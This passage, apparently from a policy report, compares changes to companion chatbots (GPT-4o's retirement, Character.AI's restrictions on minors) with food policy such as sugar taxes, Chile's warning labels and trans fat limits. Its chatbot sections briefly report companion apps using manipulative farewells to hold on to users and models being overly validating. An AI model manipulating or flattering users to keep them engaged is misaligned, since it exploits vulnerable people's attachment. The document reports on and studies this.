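A companion maker can keep an old version for attached users and give newcomers a different one, so the old version goes out of use without anyone losing a companion. A food company cannot easily do this. Campbell's could not sell the saltier soup only to people who had bought it before. The drawback of phasing out a companion this way is that the people most attached to the old version, who may be the most at risk, keep it longest.

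*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 occasions when a companion was changed or withdrawn. Immediately afterwards, Reddit posts showed more anxiety, stress, grief and language related to suicide. The posts come from people attached enough to discuss their companions online, so they are weak evidence about the average user. They also don't show whether the companion had been good for people, because someone may grieve for a relationship that helped them or for one they had come to depend on.

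### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI met similar resistance when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

Many of the protesters saw the model as more of a companion than a tool. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model, while in 13% they said they relied on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice, whatever they thought of the new model. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people posting publicly may exaggerate their grief and outrage.

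After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so the true number may have been higher. The percentage also understates demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and most users were not paying for access to it.

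The second protest was larger than the first. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and they peaked around the retirement in February. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. The protesters either did not see other models as substitutes or did not want to weaken their case by discussing them.

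This time OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT. Instead, it offered the model's qualities in successor models, whose users could choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company had also made GPT-5.2 more conversational a week before announcing GPT-4o's retirement.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o, so other companies could in principle build companions on it. But Wu points out that OpenAI removed developers' access to the latest ChatGPT version of the model on February 17. The most recent version that remained dated from November 2024, before the 2025 updates, so people who missed the ChatGPT they had known in the summer of 2025 could not get exactly that model back anywhere.

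Users said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim and, as its title indicates, found no loss of empathy. If that is right, users were missing something else, such as familiar phrasing, more agreement or a shared history.

British bread makers removed salt gradually enough for customers to get used to it, whereas Replika and OpenAI changed their products overnight. In Kirk's trial, ratings of the cold chatbots rose over the month, which suggests that people can get used to less warmth. A company could try reducing warmth in small steps, but none of these cases tested that. Doing it without telling users would deny them the choice demanded in many #keep4o posts.

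### Character.AI's restriction on minors

In October 2025, Character.AI went further than changing its chatbot's manner and announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. They could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos. The company faced lawsuits over harm to young users, so the change was not purely voluntary.

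There seems to be no published count of where these users went. Some may have stopped chatting, and others may have lied about their age, joined another companion app or turned to a general assistant. A fall in recorded teenage use of Character.AI would not by itself show which of these happened. To measure substitution, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across apps, or compare their total chatbot use before and after the change with that of teenagers who had never used Character.AI.

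The company's computing bills had at times far exceeded its subscription income, so its later bankruptcy is poor evidence that protecting minors ruined it.

### Companies with reasons to hold back

Flourish shows that a companion app can be built without trying to hold on to its users. Its maker, a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a social purpose), designed it for wellbeing. But at the time of the audit, Flourish was also the only one of the six apps without paid extras, and it does not show that such an app can win customers from PolyBuzz or Talkie.

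A company's source of revenue did not neatly predict how often its app used manipulative farewells. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues studied them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, but Chai had the lowest of the five commercial apps. Replika and Character.AI fell in between. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences.

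Some features that bring people back may simply be good. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable for an assistant that answers questions, but HH also did well on return visits, so they don't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

OpenAI has also begun to measure harm. After releasing GPT-5, it examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and outside psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Measuring signs of harm is better than counting only messages, but it doesn't show whether the other 99.85% of users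 benefit.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a company giving up some appeal to make its chatbot safer, and competition soon put pressure on that decision. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. ChatGPT kept growing into 2026, so the less validating model evidently did not stop its growth, but OpenAI had already made the successors warmer by then.

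## What sugar taxes changed

A tax on sugar or salt changes the incentives of every food company at once. In the earlier example of two soup makers, a tax of more than 3.5 on the salty recipe would make cutting salt more profitable, whatever the rival did.

Governments have mostly applied sugar taxes to soft drinks. Mexico introduced a national tax in 2014, followed by Berkeley, California, in 2015, Philadelphia in 2017 and Britain in 2018. Researchers have good evidence about what people bought afterwards, but much weaker evidence about their health.

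### Taxing sugar or taxing volume

Mexico, Berkeley and Philadelphia tax drinks by volume. Mexico began with one peso per litre of sugary drink, Berkeley with one cent per ounce, and Philadelphia with 1.5 cents per ounce, including diet drinks. Philadelphia therefore taxes a 12-ounce can of soda 18 cents whether it contains 40 grams of sugar or none. In Mexico and Berkeley, a company can avoid the tax only by removing all or nearly all of the added sugar.

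Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy depends on how sugary the drink is. Makers and importers pay it, and drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml are free of it. According to the government's guidance, *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, the rates since April 2026 have been 20.8p per litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams and 27.8p for drinks with 8 grams or more. For a 330 ml can with 10 grams per 100 ml, the levy is:

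0.33 × 27.8p = 9.2p

The table shows what the maker would owe after changing the recipe.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Sugar in the can | Levy on the can |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 33.0 g | 9.2p |
| 8 g | 26.4 g | 9.2p |
| 7.9 g | 26.1 g | 6.9p |
| 5 g | 16.5 g | 6.9p |
| 4.9 g | 16.2 g | 0 |

A company that cuts sugar from 10 grams per 100ml to 8 saves no tax, while one that goes from 5 grams to 4.9 saves 6.9p a can by removing a third of a gram. Going from 10 grams to 4.9 saves the full 9.2p, or about £917,000 on ten million cans. Makers therefore have a strong tax reason to get just below a threshold and none to go further. A charge of 0.28p per gram of sugar would raise the same 9.2p from the original can and reward every gram removed. Germany's draft tax nonetheless also uses tiers, according to *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks* (Henry, 2026).

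### How researchers estimate a tax's effect

Sales of sugary drinks were already falling in Britain before the levy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it with a decline that might have happened anyway. Where one city taxes drinks and another does not, researchers can use the second city as a comparison:

effect = change in taxed city − change in comparison city

If sales fall from 100 to 60 in the taxed city and from 100 to 95 in a comparison city, the estimated effect of the tax is a drop of 35 (40 minus 5). This assumes that sales in both cities would have followed the same trend without the tax. The comparison city must also be far enough away that people don't drive there to buy untaxed drinks, because that would raise its sales and exaggerate the estimated effect.

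Britain's tax is national, so researchers have no untaxed British city to compare. They have instead used interrupted time series, in which they fit a trend to purchases before the tax, project it forward and measure how far actual purchases depart from it. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, applied this method to purchases scanned by about 22,000 households. They also tracked shampoo, conditioner and liquid soap, which the tax should not affect, to control for general changes in shopping.

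The British government announced the levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. A baseline trend fitted to the months just before April 2018 would therefore include any early reformulation. Rogers and colleagues used the two years before the announcement as the baseline for their main estimate.

Other events can still distort these estimates. The same method showed purchases of bottled water 15.7% below trend, a much bigger percentage change than Rogers and colleagues found for sugar, though the levy does not apply to water. They suspect that shoppers were avoiding single-use plastic after the BBC series *Blue Planet II*.

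### Reformulation before the first payment

Most of the reformulation in Britain happened before the sugar tax took effect. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) tracked drinks on supermarket websites. Before the announcement, 52% of the drinks that the levy could cover had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. Fifty days before the levy began, the share was 19.5 percentage points below its projected trend, nearly three-fifths of the 33.8-point gap reached by February 2019. Among exempt fruit juices and milk drinks, the share fell by only 7.9 points.

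These figures give every product equal weight, however much of it is sold. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2021), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, used sales data. They estimate that the levy cut intake from soft drinks by just under 6,500 calories per person a year, or about 18 a day, and that more than 80% of this cut came from reformulation between the levy's announcement and its start. Kemp was affiliated with AG Barr, the maker of Irn-Bru, which had an interest in the result, but Scarborough's team found much the same timing using different data.

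Tax revenue is further evidence of this. The government had forecast £520 million in the first year but collected £240 million, according to its 2025 consultation response, *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*.

### How much less sugar people bought

According to that document, the levy removed almost half the sugar from shop-bought soft drinks. But Rogers and colleagues find that a year after the levy began, the average household was buying only 8 grams (2.7%) less sugar a week in soft drinks than expected from the earlier trend.

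Part of the gap comes from which drinks are counted. Rogers and colleagues include milk and fruit juice, which supplied about 220 of the 307 grams of sugar that households bought each week in drinks. In the drinks that the levy could cover, sugar fell from about 120 grams a week before the announcement to 70 grams in the levy's first year, a 42% drop that is close to the government's figure. But sugar from these drinks was already falling steeply before the announcement, and Rogers and colleagues project that most of the drop would have happened without a levy.

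The projection could understate the levy's effect. The earlier decline might have slowed even without the levy, or companies might already have been cutting sugar before 2016 because they expected a tax. The researchers also retracted an earlier version of the estimate, which had put the reduction at about 10%, after discovering that they had used the wrong weighting variable.

For a household of 2.4 people, 8 grams a week comes to about 2 calories per person a day, a ninth of Dickson's estimate. Dickson and colleagues covered most of the soft drinks market, whereas Rogers and colleagues counted only drinks that people took home. The two teams also built their projections differently. Dietary surveys suggest a larger effect than either. LSHTM's *'Sugar tax' on soft drinks shown to reduce sugar intake* reports that a year after the levy, adults were consuming over two teaspoons less sugar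 a day and children almost one teaspoon less. Those figures rely on what people say they consume. It is well established that the levy reduced sugar intake, but not by how much.

People could also have replaced the sugar from drinks with sweets. Rogers and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in confectionery, but their central estimate was an extra 18 grams of sugar a week, more than twice the reduction from drinks. The range was from 16 grams less to 52 grams more, so the data are too imprecise to rule out substitution.

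### Prices and pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a tax that ends up in the shop price. Scarborough and colleagues found that drinks in the higher band, which were taxed at 24p per litre, rose in price by 7.5p per litre, a pass-through of 31%. Drinks in the lower band got cheaper, while drinks below the tax threshold rose by 3.6p per litre. Companies may have spread the cost of the tax across their ranges, which would weaken a shopper's incentive to choose the diet version.

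Dickson and colleagues found that brands that kept their sugar raised prices by more than the levy on average, and that people bought around 18% less of the levied drinks. Their price estimate is probably a better guide to what shoppers paid than the one from Scarborough's team, because it reflects what shoppers bought, while Scarborough's team gave every listed product equal weight.

American estimates vary too. In Berkeley, the economists John Cawley and David Frisvold found that shops passed on 43% of the tax. Shops in a small city can't easily charge more when untaxed competitors are a short drive away. In Philadelphia, Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao found that shops passed on 97% of the tax, which raised prices by 34%.

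### Shopping across the city line

Philadelphia's residents could also avoid the tax by shopping in the suburbs. Christina Roberto of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues found that sales of taxed drinks at chain stores in the city fell by 51%, and that extra sales in neighbouring postcodes offset about a quarter of this, leaving a net reduction of 38%. Seiler and colleagues, who used a different set of stores, found that sales in the city fell by 46%, and that cross-border shopping offset more than half of this, leaving a net reduction of 22%.

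People bought much less of the taxed drinks, though counting only purchases inside the city would have overstated the reduction by a third or more. An evaluation of five American cities found that purchases were down 33% two years after the taxes began (cited in Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2025, *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks following the UK soft drinks industry levy*).

In Mexico, where shoppers could avoid the tax only by leaving the country, purchases of taxed drinks were about 6% below trend in the first year and 10% below in the second. The tax raised prices by about 10%, so purchases fell roughly in proportion. The decline appears to have levelled off in the third year.

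### Weight, teeth and sweeteners

Even a successful drinks tax should have only a modest effect on weight. Kevin Hall, who led the feeding trials, has estimated with colleagues that a lasting change of about 24 calories a day eventually changes an adult's weight by one kilogram. By that estimate, cutting Dickson's 18 calories a day would eventually lower weight by about 750 grams, and cutting the 2 calories implied by Rogers's estimate would lower it by about 80 grams, if people did not make up the calories elsewhere. Researchers would struggle to detect the smaller change in national statistics.

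The best British evidence on weight comes from measurements of schoolchildren in England. Nina Rogers and colleagues found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower after the levy than expected from the earlier trend. They found no comparable fall among boys of that age or among children aged 4 and 5. The levy could have reduced obesity only among older girls, but comparing several groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a fall by chance.

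The evidence on teeth is somewhat stronger, because sugar causes decay directly. *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* cites a 12% relative reduction in children's hospital admissions to have decayed teeth removed. The reduction was 28.6% among those aged up to 4 and 5.5% among those aged 5 to 9. These estimates also depend on projecting a trend, and admissions depend on how many operations hospitals can perform as well as on how many children have bad teeth.

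Sweeteners replaced much of the sugar. Purchases of sugar-free drinks rose by 42% between the two years before the announcement and the first year of the levy. Some members of the public objected to the sweeteners during the government's consultation, and the World Health Organization advises against relying on them to control weight or prevent disease. However, in a randomised trial in the Netherlands, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children either a sugary or an artificially sweetened drink every day for 18 months, and the children given the artificially sweetened drink gained about a kilogram less. The trial could not show whether sweeteners carry other risks over decades.

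Because manufacturers could replace sugar with sweeteners, the levy changed what was in drinks without necessarily making them less palatable. A cola can lose half its sugar and stay close to its bliss point. This is harder to achieve with the biscuits and chocolate in Britain's voluntary sugar programme.

### How high the tax should be

Health damage alone does not justify a tax, since people may knowingly accept some risk for a drink they enjoy. Economists look for harms that buyers leave out of their decision. These are external costs, such as treatment that other taxpayers fund, and internalities, which are later harms to the buyers themselves.

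Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky worked out the best tax on this basis in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, published in 2019. In simplified form, it is:

tax = m(1 + s) + e − r

- *m* is the average marginal internality, meaning the unconsidered cost to buyers of the drinks they would give up because of the tax.
- *s* is an adjustment for who benefits. It is positive if the people whose mistakes the tax corrects are mainly poor, since society may value their gains more.
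- *e* is the external cost.
- *r* is the cost of taking money from poorer buyers. It shrinks when people respond strongly to prices, because they then avoid more of the tax.

If *m* and *e* are each 10p per litre, *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 5p, the best tax is 12p + 10p − 5p = 17p per litre.

The internality is the hardest part to measure. Allcott and colleagues surveyed American households whose purchases a market research company was already recording, asking about nutrition and self-control over sugary drinks. They compared households with similar incomes and tastes, and estimated that the average household would consume 38–48% fewer soft drinks if it had a dietician's knowledge and perfect self-control (cited in Brogaard and Vyas, 2026, *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*).

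The economists express such a gap in money by finding the price rise that would cut purchases by the same amount. If better-informed, self-controlled households buy 30% less, and each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1.5%, a 20% price rise would close the gap. For a drink that costs £1 a litre, the internality is 20p a litre.

The weakness of this method is that people who know a lot about nutrition may also differ from others in ways the survey missed. Some may like cola less, and if that taste is counted as good judgement, the calculated tax will be too high.

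Allcott and colleagues estimate that the optimal tax for the United States as a whole is 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. They find that a city's best rate could be up to 60% lower, because residents can shop elsewhere. Berkeley's and Philadelphia's rates would therefore be reasonable for a country but may be too high for a city. The higher of Britain's two rates is about 1.1 cents per ounce at $1.30 to the pound, near the bottom of their range for the United States.

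### Who pays and who cuts back

Drinks taxes are usually criticized as regressive, because poorer people buy more sugary drinks and spend a larger share of their income on them. Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that before the levy, households with incomes below £20,000 bought four times as much sugar in soft drinks as those above £50,000. But the poorer households also changed most. Nineteen months after the levy began, they were buying 14.0% less sugar in drinks than the trend predicted, while the richest group was buying 3.4% more. Households with children bought 13.7% less. If the tax prevents large health costs, poorer families may gain overall even though they pay more tax.

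Reformulation also eases the financial burden, since nobody pays the levy on a drink whose sugar content has fallen below the threshold. Some people are worse off, because they preferred the old recipe or already drank sugary drinks in moderation.

Another objection is that the tax misses the people who consume the most sugar. Pierre Dubois, Rachel Griffith and Martin O'Connell studied drinks that British people bought on the go, and used each person's past choices to predict how that person would respond to a tax. They found that it would reduce young people's sugar intake fairly effectively but would work less well on people whose whole diet was high in sugar. They also concluded that the tax was unlikely to be strongly regressive, especially once they counted the benefit to people of avoiding harm to themselves that they overlook when buying drinks.

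Their prediction is about how shoppers respond to prices, but reformulation also affects people who ignore prices. After the levy, sugar from soft drinks fell by about a third in the quarter of households with the most sugar in their diets, and by a quarter in the households with the least. These are raw changes in Brogaard and Vyas's data, not corrected for earlier trends. The high-sugar households still bought 18% of their soft drinks from the sweetest band, compared with 6% for the low-sugar households.

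### Moving the threshold

Companies reformulated their drinks to fall just below the threshold. Drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml made up 2% of the litres that British households bought before the levy and 10% afterwards. The government later proposed lowering the threshold to 4 grams, but drinks makers complained that this was "moving the goalposts" after they had paid to reformulate. In November 2025 the government said it would lower the threshold to 4.5 grams on 1 January 2028. It will also end the exemption for milk-based and plant-based drinks with added sugar, with an allowance for the lactose naturally present in milk.

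The change is not yet law. HMRC's *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) set out draft legislation in July 2026 for a technical consultation that ran until September, and the government plans to include the legislation in a Finance Bill. The Grocer lists Pepsi and Lucozade among the winners from the final decision, and Dr Pepper, at 4.9 grams, among the drinks the levy will apply to.

Brogaard and Vyas expect the reforms to cut intake by only 0.3 calories per person a day. Their model also produces an odd result, shown here for moderate switching between drinks.

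| Share of affected drinks that makers reformulate | Fall in sugar from soft drinks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.06% |
| 65% | 1.14% |
| All | 1.43% |

In the model, sugar falls most if no company changes its recipe. A drink that goes from 4.9 grams to 4.4 loses little sugar but escapes the levy, so its price does not rise and its buyers have no new reason to switch to a diet drink. The model assumes that companies reformulate the drinks closest to the threshold first, so partial reformulation reduces sugar least. The government's central assumption is 65% reformulation, based on the share of products that dropped below 5 grams the first time.

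The reforms also don't raise the rate on the sweetest soft drinks. In the model, adding 7p per litre to the higher rate would have the same average effect but cut the intake of the highest-sugar households by 0.62 calories a day instead of 0.42. According to BMJ Group's *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity for public health*, the government considered a new tier for drinks with at least 10 grams in its review but left it out of the consultation.

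### Taxes that did not last

Denmark introduced a tax on saturated fat in October 2011 and abolished it 15 months later. Businesses complained about the paperwork, and politicians worried about jobs and about Danes shopping in Germany and Sweden. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began taxing sweetened drinks at one cent per ounce in August 2017 and stopped in December, after a public backlash and heavy lobbying by the industry.

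A tax could change what people bought and still be repealed. Lisa Powell and colleagues found that sales of taxed drinks in Cook County fell by 27%, or 21% after allowing for cross-border shopping. But shoppers there saw the tax on their receipts from the first day, and the county had openly introduced it to close a budget gap. British companies had two years to change their recipes before the levy began, and by then many of their customers saw no tax because their drinks contained too little sugar to be taxed.

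## What food labels, ingredient limits and marketing rules changed

Governments can also try to change diets without taxes. A label can correct a shopper's mistaken belief about a product. A legal threshold, such as the sugar level at which a product must carry a warning, gives companies a target when they reformulate. A ban removes an option for every company at once, so none loses customers to a rival that keeps using it.

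### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warning labels on food nationwide. A packaged food must carry a black octagon on the front for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and the government tightened them in 2018 and 2019. Foods without added sugar, salt or fat are exempt, so plain oats carry no label even though they exceed the calorie limit.

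In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied nearly three years of breakfast cereal purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. To learn what people believe about cereals without labels, they surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina. Respondents' guesses correlated fairly well with actual sugar content (0.76) but only weakly with actual calories (0.26).

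In their model, shoppers know a cereal's taste and price but have to guess how unhealthy it is. In simplified form, they choose the cereal with the highest:

expected value = taste − price − h × expected calories

Here *h* is the harm that a shopper attaches to each calorie. A label changes only the last term, and it matters most for products that people had misjudged. Suppose shoppers think one cereal has between 280 and 360 calories per 100 grams and another has between 340 and 420, with every value in each range equally likely. Both then get a label showing that they exceed 350 calories per 100 grams.

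| Believed range | Expected calories before label | Expected calories after label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 to 360 | 320 | 355 | +35 |
| 340 to 420 | 380 | 385 | +5 |

Purchases followed this pattern. After adjusting for price, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. Labelled cereals that people had thought were fairly low in calories had a lasting drop of about 40%. Those that people already knew were high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded after six months. Shoppers switched to unlabelled cereals such as oatmeal, which were cheaper but, by the model's estimate, less tasty.

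Companies changed their recipes too. Of the 55 cereals that exceeded the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, eight of them stopping right at the threshold. Of the 27 over the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Cereal makers, like British drinks makers under the sugar levy, had little reason to go further. Weighted by earlier sales, the average cereal lost 11.5% of its sugar and 2.8% of its calories.

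Barahona and colleagues simulated the market with and without companies' responses to separate the effect of shoppers' choices from the effect of new recipes. They expressed the benefit to shoppers in money, counting health, price and taste.

| What companies could change | Average gain per shopper per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.27 |
| Prices | $0.25 |
| Prices and recipes | $0.46 |

New recipes account for nearly half of the gain, even though they cost more to make. That gain came from calories, not sugar. Companies removed just enough sugar to avoid the label, which left more sugar in the average unlabelled cereal. The total gain is small, at 1.8% of cereal spending and only 8% of what the model predicts if shoppers knew exactly what every cereal contained.

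The best threshold depends on whether companies change their recipes in response. In a simpler version of the model that covers only sugar, a threshold of 16.5 grams per 100 grams would be best if recipes were fixed, because it would give shoppers the most information. If companies can change their recipes, the best threshold falls to 8.5 grams. Chile's threshold for solid food has been 10 grams since 2019.

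In the same model, the best sugar tax would cut sugar intake 31% more than the best label but leave shoppers with a smaller overall gain, because even well-informed people would pay it. The tax can produce the larger gain if people eat too much through lack of self-control. This matters for engineered palatability because someone may know what is in a packet of biscuits and still finish it. Barahona and colleagues also assume that companies keep the taste the same when they reformulate, in which case labels can make a food healthier without making it less tempting.

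### Chile's labels, advertising and schools

Chile's labelling law also bans the sale of labelled products in schools and the advertising of them to children under 14. In 2021, Lindsey Smith Taillie of the University of North Carolina and colleagues evaluated the labels and bans together, comparing household purchases up to the end of 2017 with the earlier trend. Calories from products over the limits fell by 24%, or about 49 a day per person. But people bought more of other products, so total calories fell by only 16 a day, or 3.5%. Total sugar fell by 10%.

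The 24% overstates how much people changed their habits, because products whose makers cut enough sugar to lose the label moved out of the labelled group. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law took effect. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle use different methods and estimate that sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6% across many types of food. They find that people mostly switched between products of the same type rather than from one type of food to another.

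Taillie's data can't show which rule changed what people bought. The rules all took effect nationwide on the same day, so no region had labels without an advertising ban. The publicity around the law may also have affected purchases.

Araya, Elberg and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, were able to isolate the effect of labels because labelled packets reached the shelves at different times in the weeks before the legal deadline. The researchers compared purchases of the same product with and without a label before the other rules applied. Labels reduced demand for cereal but not for chocolate or cookies. This fits the idea that labels work by correcting beliefs, since most people probably already know that chocolate is fattening.

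### Calorie counts and star ratings

Calorie counts on menus have had less effect. A Cochrane review published in 2025 combined 25 studies of calorie labels, most of them on menus, and found that people chose about 1.8% fewer calories when they saw labels, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. In England, large restaurant and café chains have had to display calories since April 2022. Megan Polden and colleagues surveyed more than 6,500 customers before and after the rule and found no significant change in the calories they bought or ate. The share who noticed the labels rose only from 17% to 32%.

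Early effects can also fade. Joshua Petimar and colleagues followed 104 fast-food restaurants in the southern United States that began displaying calories in 2017. The average order fell by 60 calories at first, then crept back up by 0.71 a week. After a year, the remaining reduction was:

60 − 52 × 0.71 ≈ 23 calories

Calorie counts give customers a number to interpret while ordering but set no limit for restaurants to meet. Restaurants may still change their menus somewhat in response. Anna Grummon and colleagues found that after labelling became mandatory, large American chains did not change the calories in existing dishes, but their new dishes had about 113 fewer calories on average than those introduced before.

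Positive ratings have a different weakness when they are voluntary, because companies can leave off low scores. Australia and New Zealand introduced a voluntary scheme in 2014 that gives packaged foods between half a star and five stars. By 2018, only 28% of eligible Australian products showed their rating, and about three-quarters of those had at least three stars. Many companies evidently expected to lose more by showing a low score than by showing none, even though in theory shoppers should suspect any product without stars, which would push all but the worst to display them.

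The United States has a similar voluntary claim. Companies can call a food "healthy" if it contains enough from recommended food groups and stays within limits on saturated fat, sodium and added sugar. A company that makes sweets can ignore the claim, and companies that use it have until February 25, 2028 to comply with the updated criteria (Nordqvist, 2026, *FDA’s updated healthy claim gives food brands a reason to review packaging*).

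Front-of-pack nutrition labels may affect purchases less in shops than in laboratory studies. Pierre Dubois and colleagues tested four such labels in a randomised trial in 60 French supermarkets. The most effective, a colour-coded grade from A to E called Nutri-Score, raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but did not reduce purchases of the least healthy. The labels' effects on the overall nutritional quality of purchases were on average 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies.

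### American labels and the definition of ultra-processed food

The United States has no mandatory front-of-pack nutrition label. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed one that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high. It would apply to most packaged foods, according to Manatt's *How Do You Define Ultra-Processed Food*. The rule was still not final in December 2026. Mayne (2026), a former FDA official, writes in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* that finishing it should be a top priority.

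In July 2025, the government asked for information to help define ultra-processed food, and it published a draft definition on December 2, 2026. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had said in June that the definition could lead to major changes in front-of-pack labels (Crawford, 2026, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition*), but at the December announcement he described it as a draft for research. The administration stated that it "does not decide that foods meeting the proposed definition are harmful", and it will not use the definition in its school lunch programme.

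*Trump administration proposes new definition for ultraprocessed food* (Godoy and Fadel, 2026) reports that the proposed definition covers foods with artificial colours, chemical preservatives or non-nutritive sweeteners. Mayne reads it as also covering foods with any thickener. Foods that meet the FDA's standard for "healthy" are exempt, but that standard is strict. For example, a yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre found in citrus fruit, would be ultra-processed if it had more than 2.5 grams of added sugar.

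The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that has long campaigned for stricter food rules, argues that the government's proposed definition of ultra-processed foods does not precisely capture the foods linked to poor health (*Consumer group questions government's proposed definition of ultra-processed foods*, Food Safety News, 2026). Ibrahim warns in the libertarian magazine Reason that the definition could discourage healthy eating and that later regulation could raise prices (*RFK Jr. finally defined 'ultra-processed' foods*, 2026).

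Klatt (2026), a nutrition scientist, gives the most detailed scientific criticism in *Paracelsus Weeps*. Klatt points out that NOVA already classes unsweetened almond milk with an emulsifier as ultra-processed, but not Lay's potato chips, and thinks many of NOVA's faults carry over to the federal draft. Many companies could remove their additives without changing the properties that make the food risky.

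Chile's experience makes this a serious objection to using the definition on labels. Companies there cut calories and sugar to just below the limits because the law measured them. If a warning depended on additives, a snack maker could replace a colouring and a preservative and keep the same soft texture and energy density. In the feeding trials, texture and energy density had much clearer effects on how much people ate than additives did.

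### Warnings and free speech

A mandatory "ultra-processed" label would also face a legal obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Courts generally let the government require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome, such as a nutrition table. Mayne doubts that a warning about ultra-processed food would qualify, because scientists dispute the definition and most of the evidence concerns whole diets rather than individual products. Mayne says no country has yet required such a label.

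In 2015 San Francisco passed a law requiring billboards and similar advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that the drinks contribute to "obesity, diabetes, and tooth decay". The warning had to fill 20% of the advertisement. The American Beverage Association sued, and in January 2019 a federal appeals court blocked the law before it took effect. The city's own evidence indicated that a warning half the required size would work, so the court found the larger one unjustified and likely to burden advertisers' speech.

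The majority did not decide whether the warning was accurate. Two judges would have ruled against it because it did not distinguish type 2 diabetes from type 1, which sugar does not cause. New York City's salt warning survived a challenge in state court. Chain restaurants there must print a small salt-shaker symbol next to any dish with at least 2,300 milligrams of sodium, the recommended daily limit. A precise factual threshold and a small symbol seem easier to defend than a broad claim about disease. That difference also matters for any warning a government might require on chatbots.

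### Trans fat

The most successful ingredient limit is the one on industrial trans fat, which forms when manufacturers partially hydrogenate vegetable oil to make it more solid. They used it in margarine, pastries and frying oil because it was cheap and kept well. Trans fat raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind. O’Neill notes that intakes above just 1% of calories raise the risk of heart disease. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, that is about 2.2 grams.

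In 2003, Denmark became the first country to limit industrial trans fat, capping it at 2% of the fat in any food. Steen Stender and colleagues bought large servings of McDonald's fries and chicken nuggets in many countries in 2004 and 2005. The meal contained about 10 grams of trans fat in New York but less than 1 gram in Denmark. The limit had not forced McDonald's to take the meal off the Danish menu.

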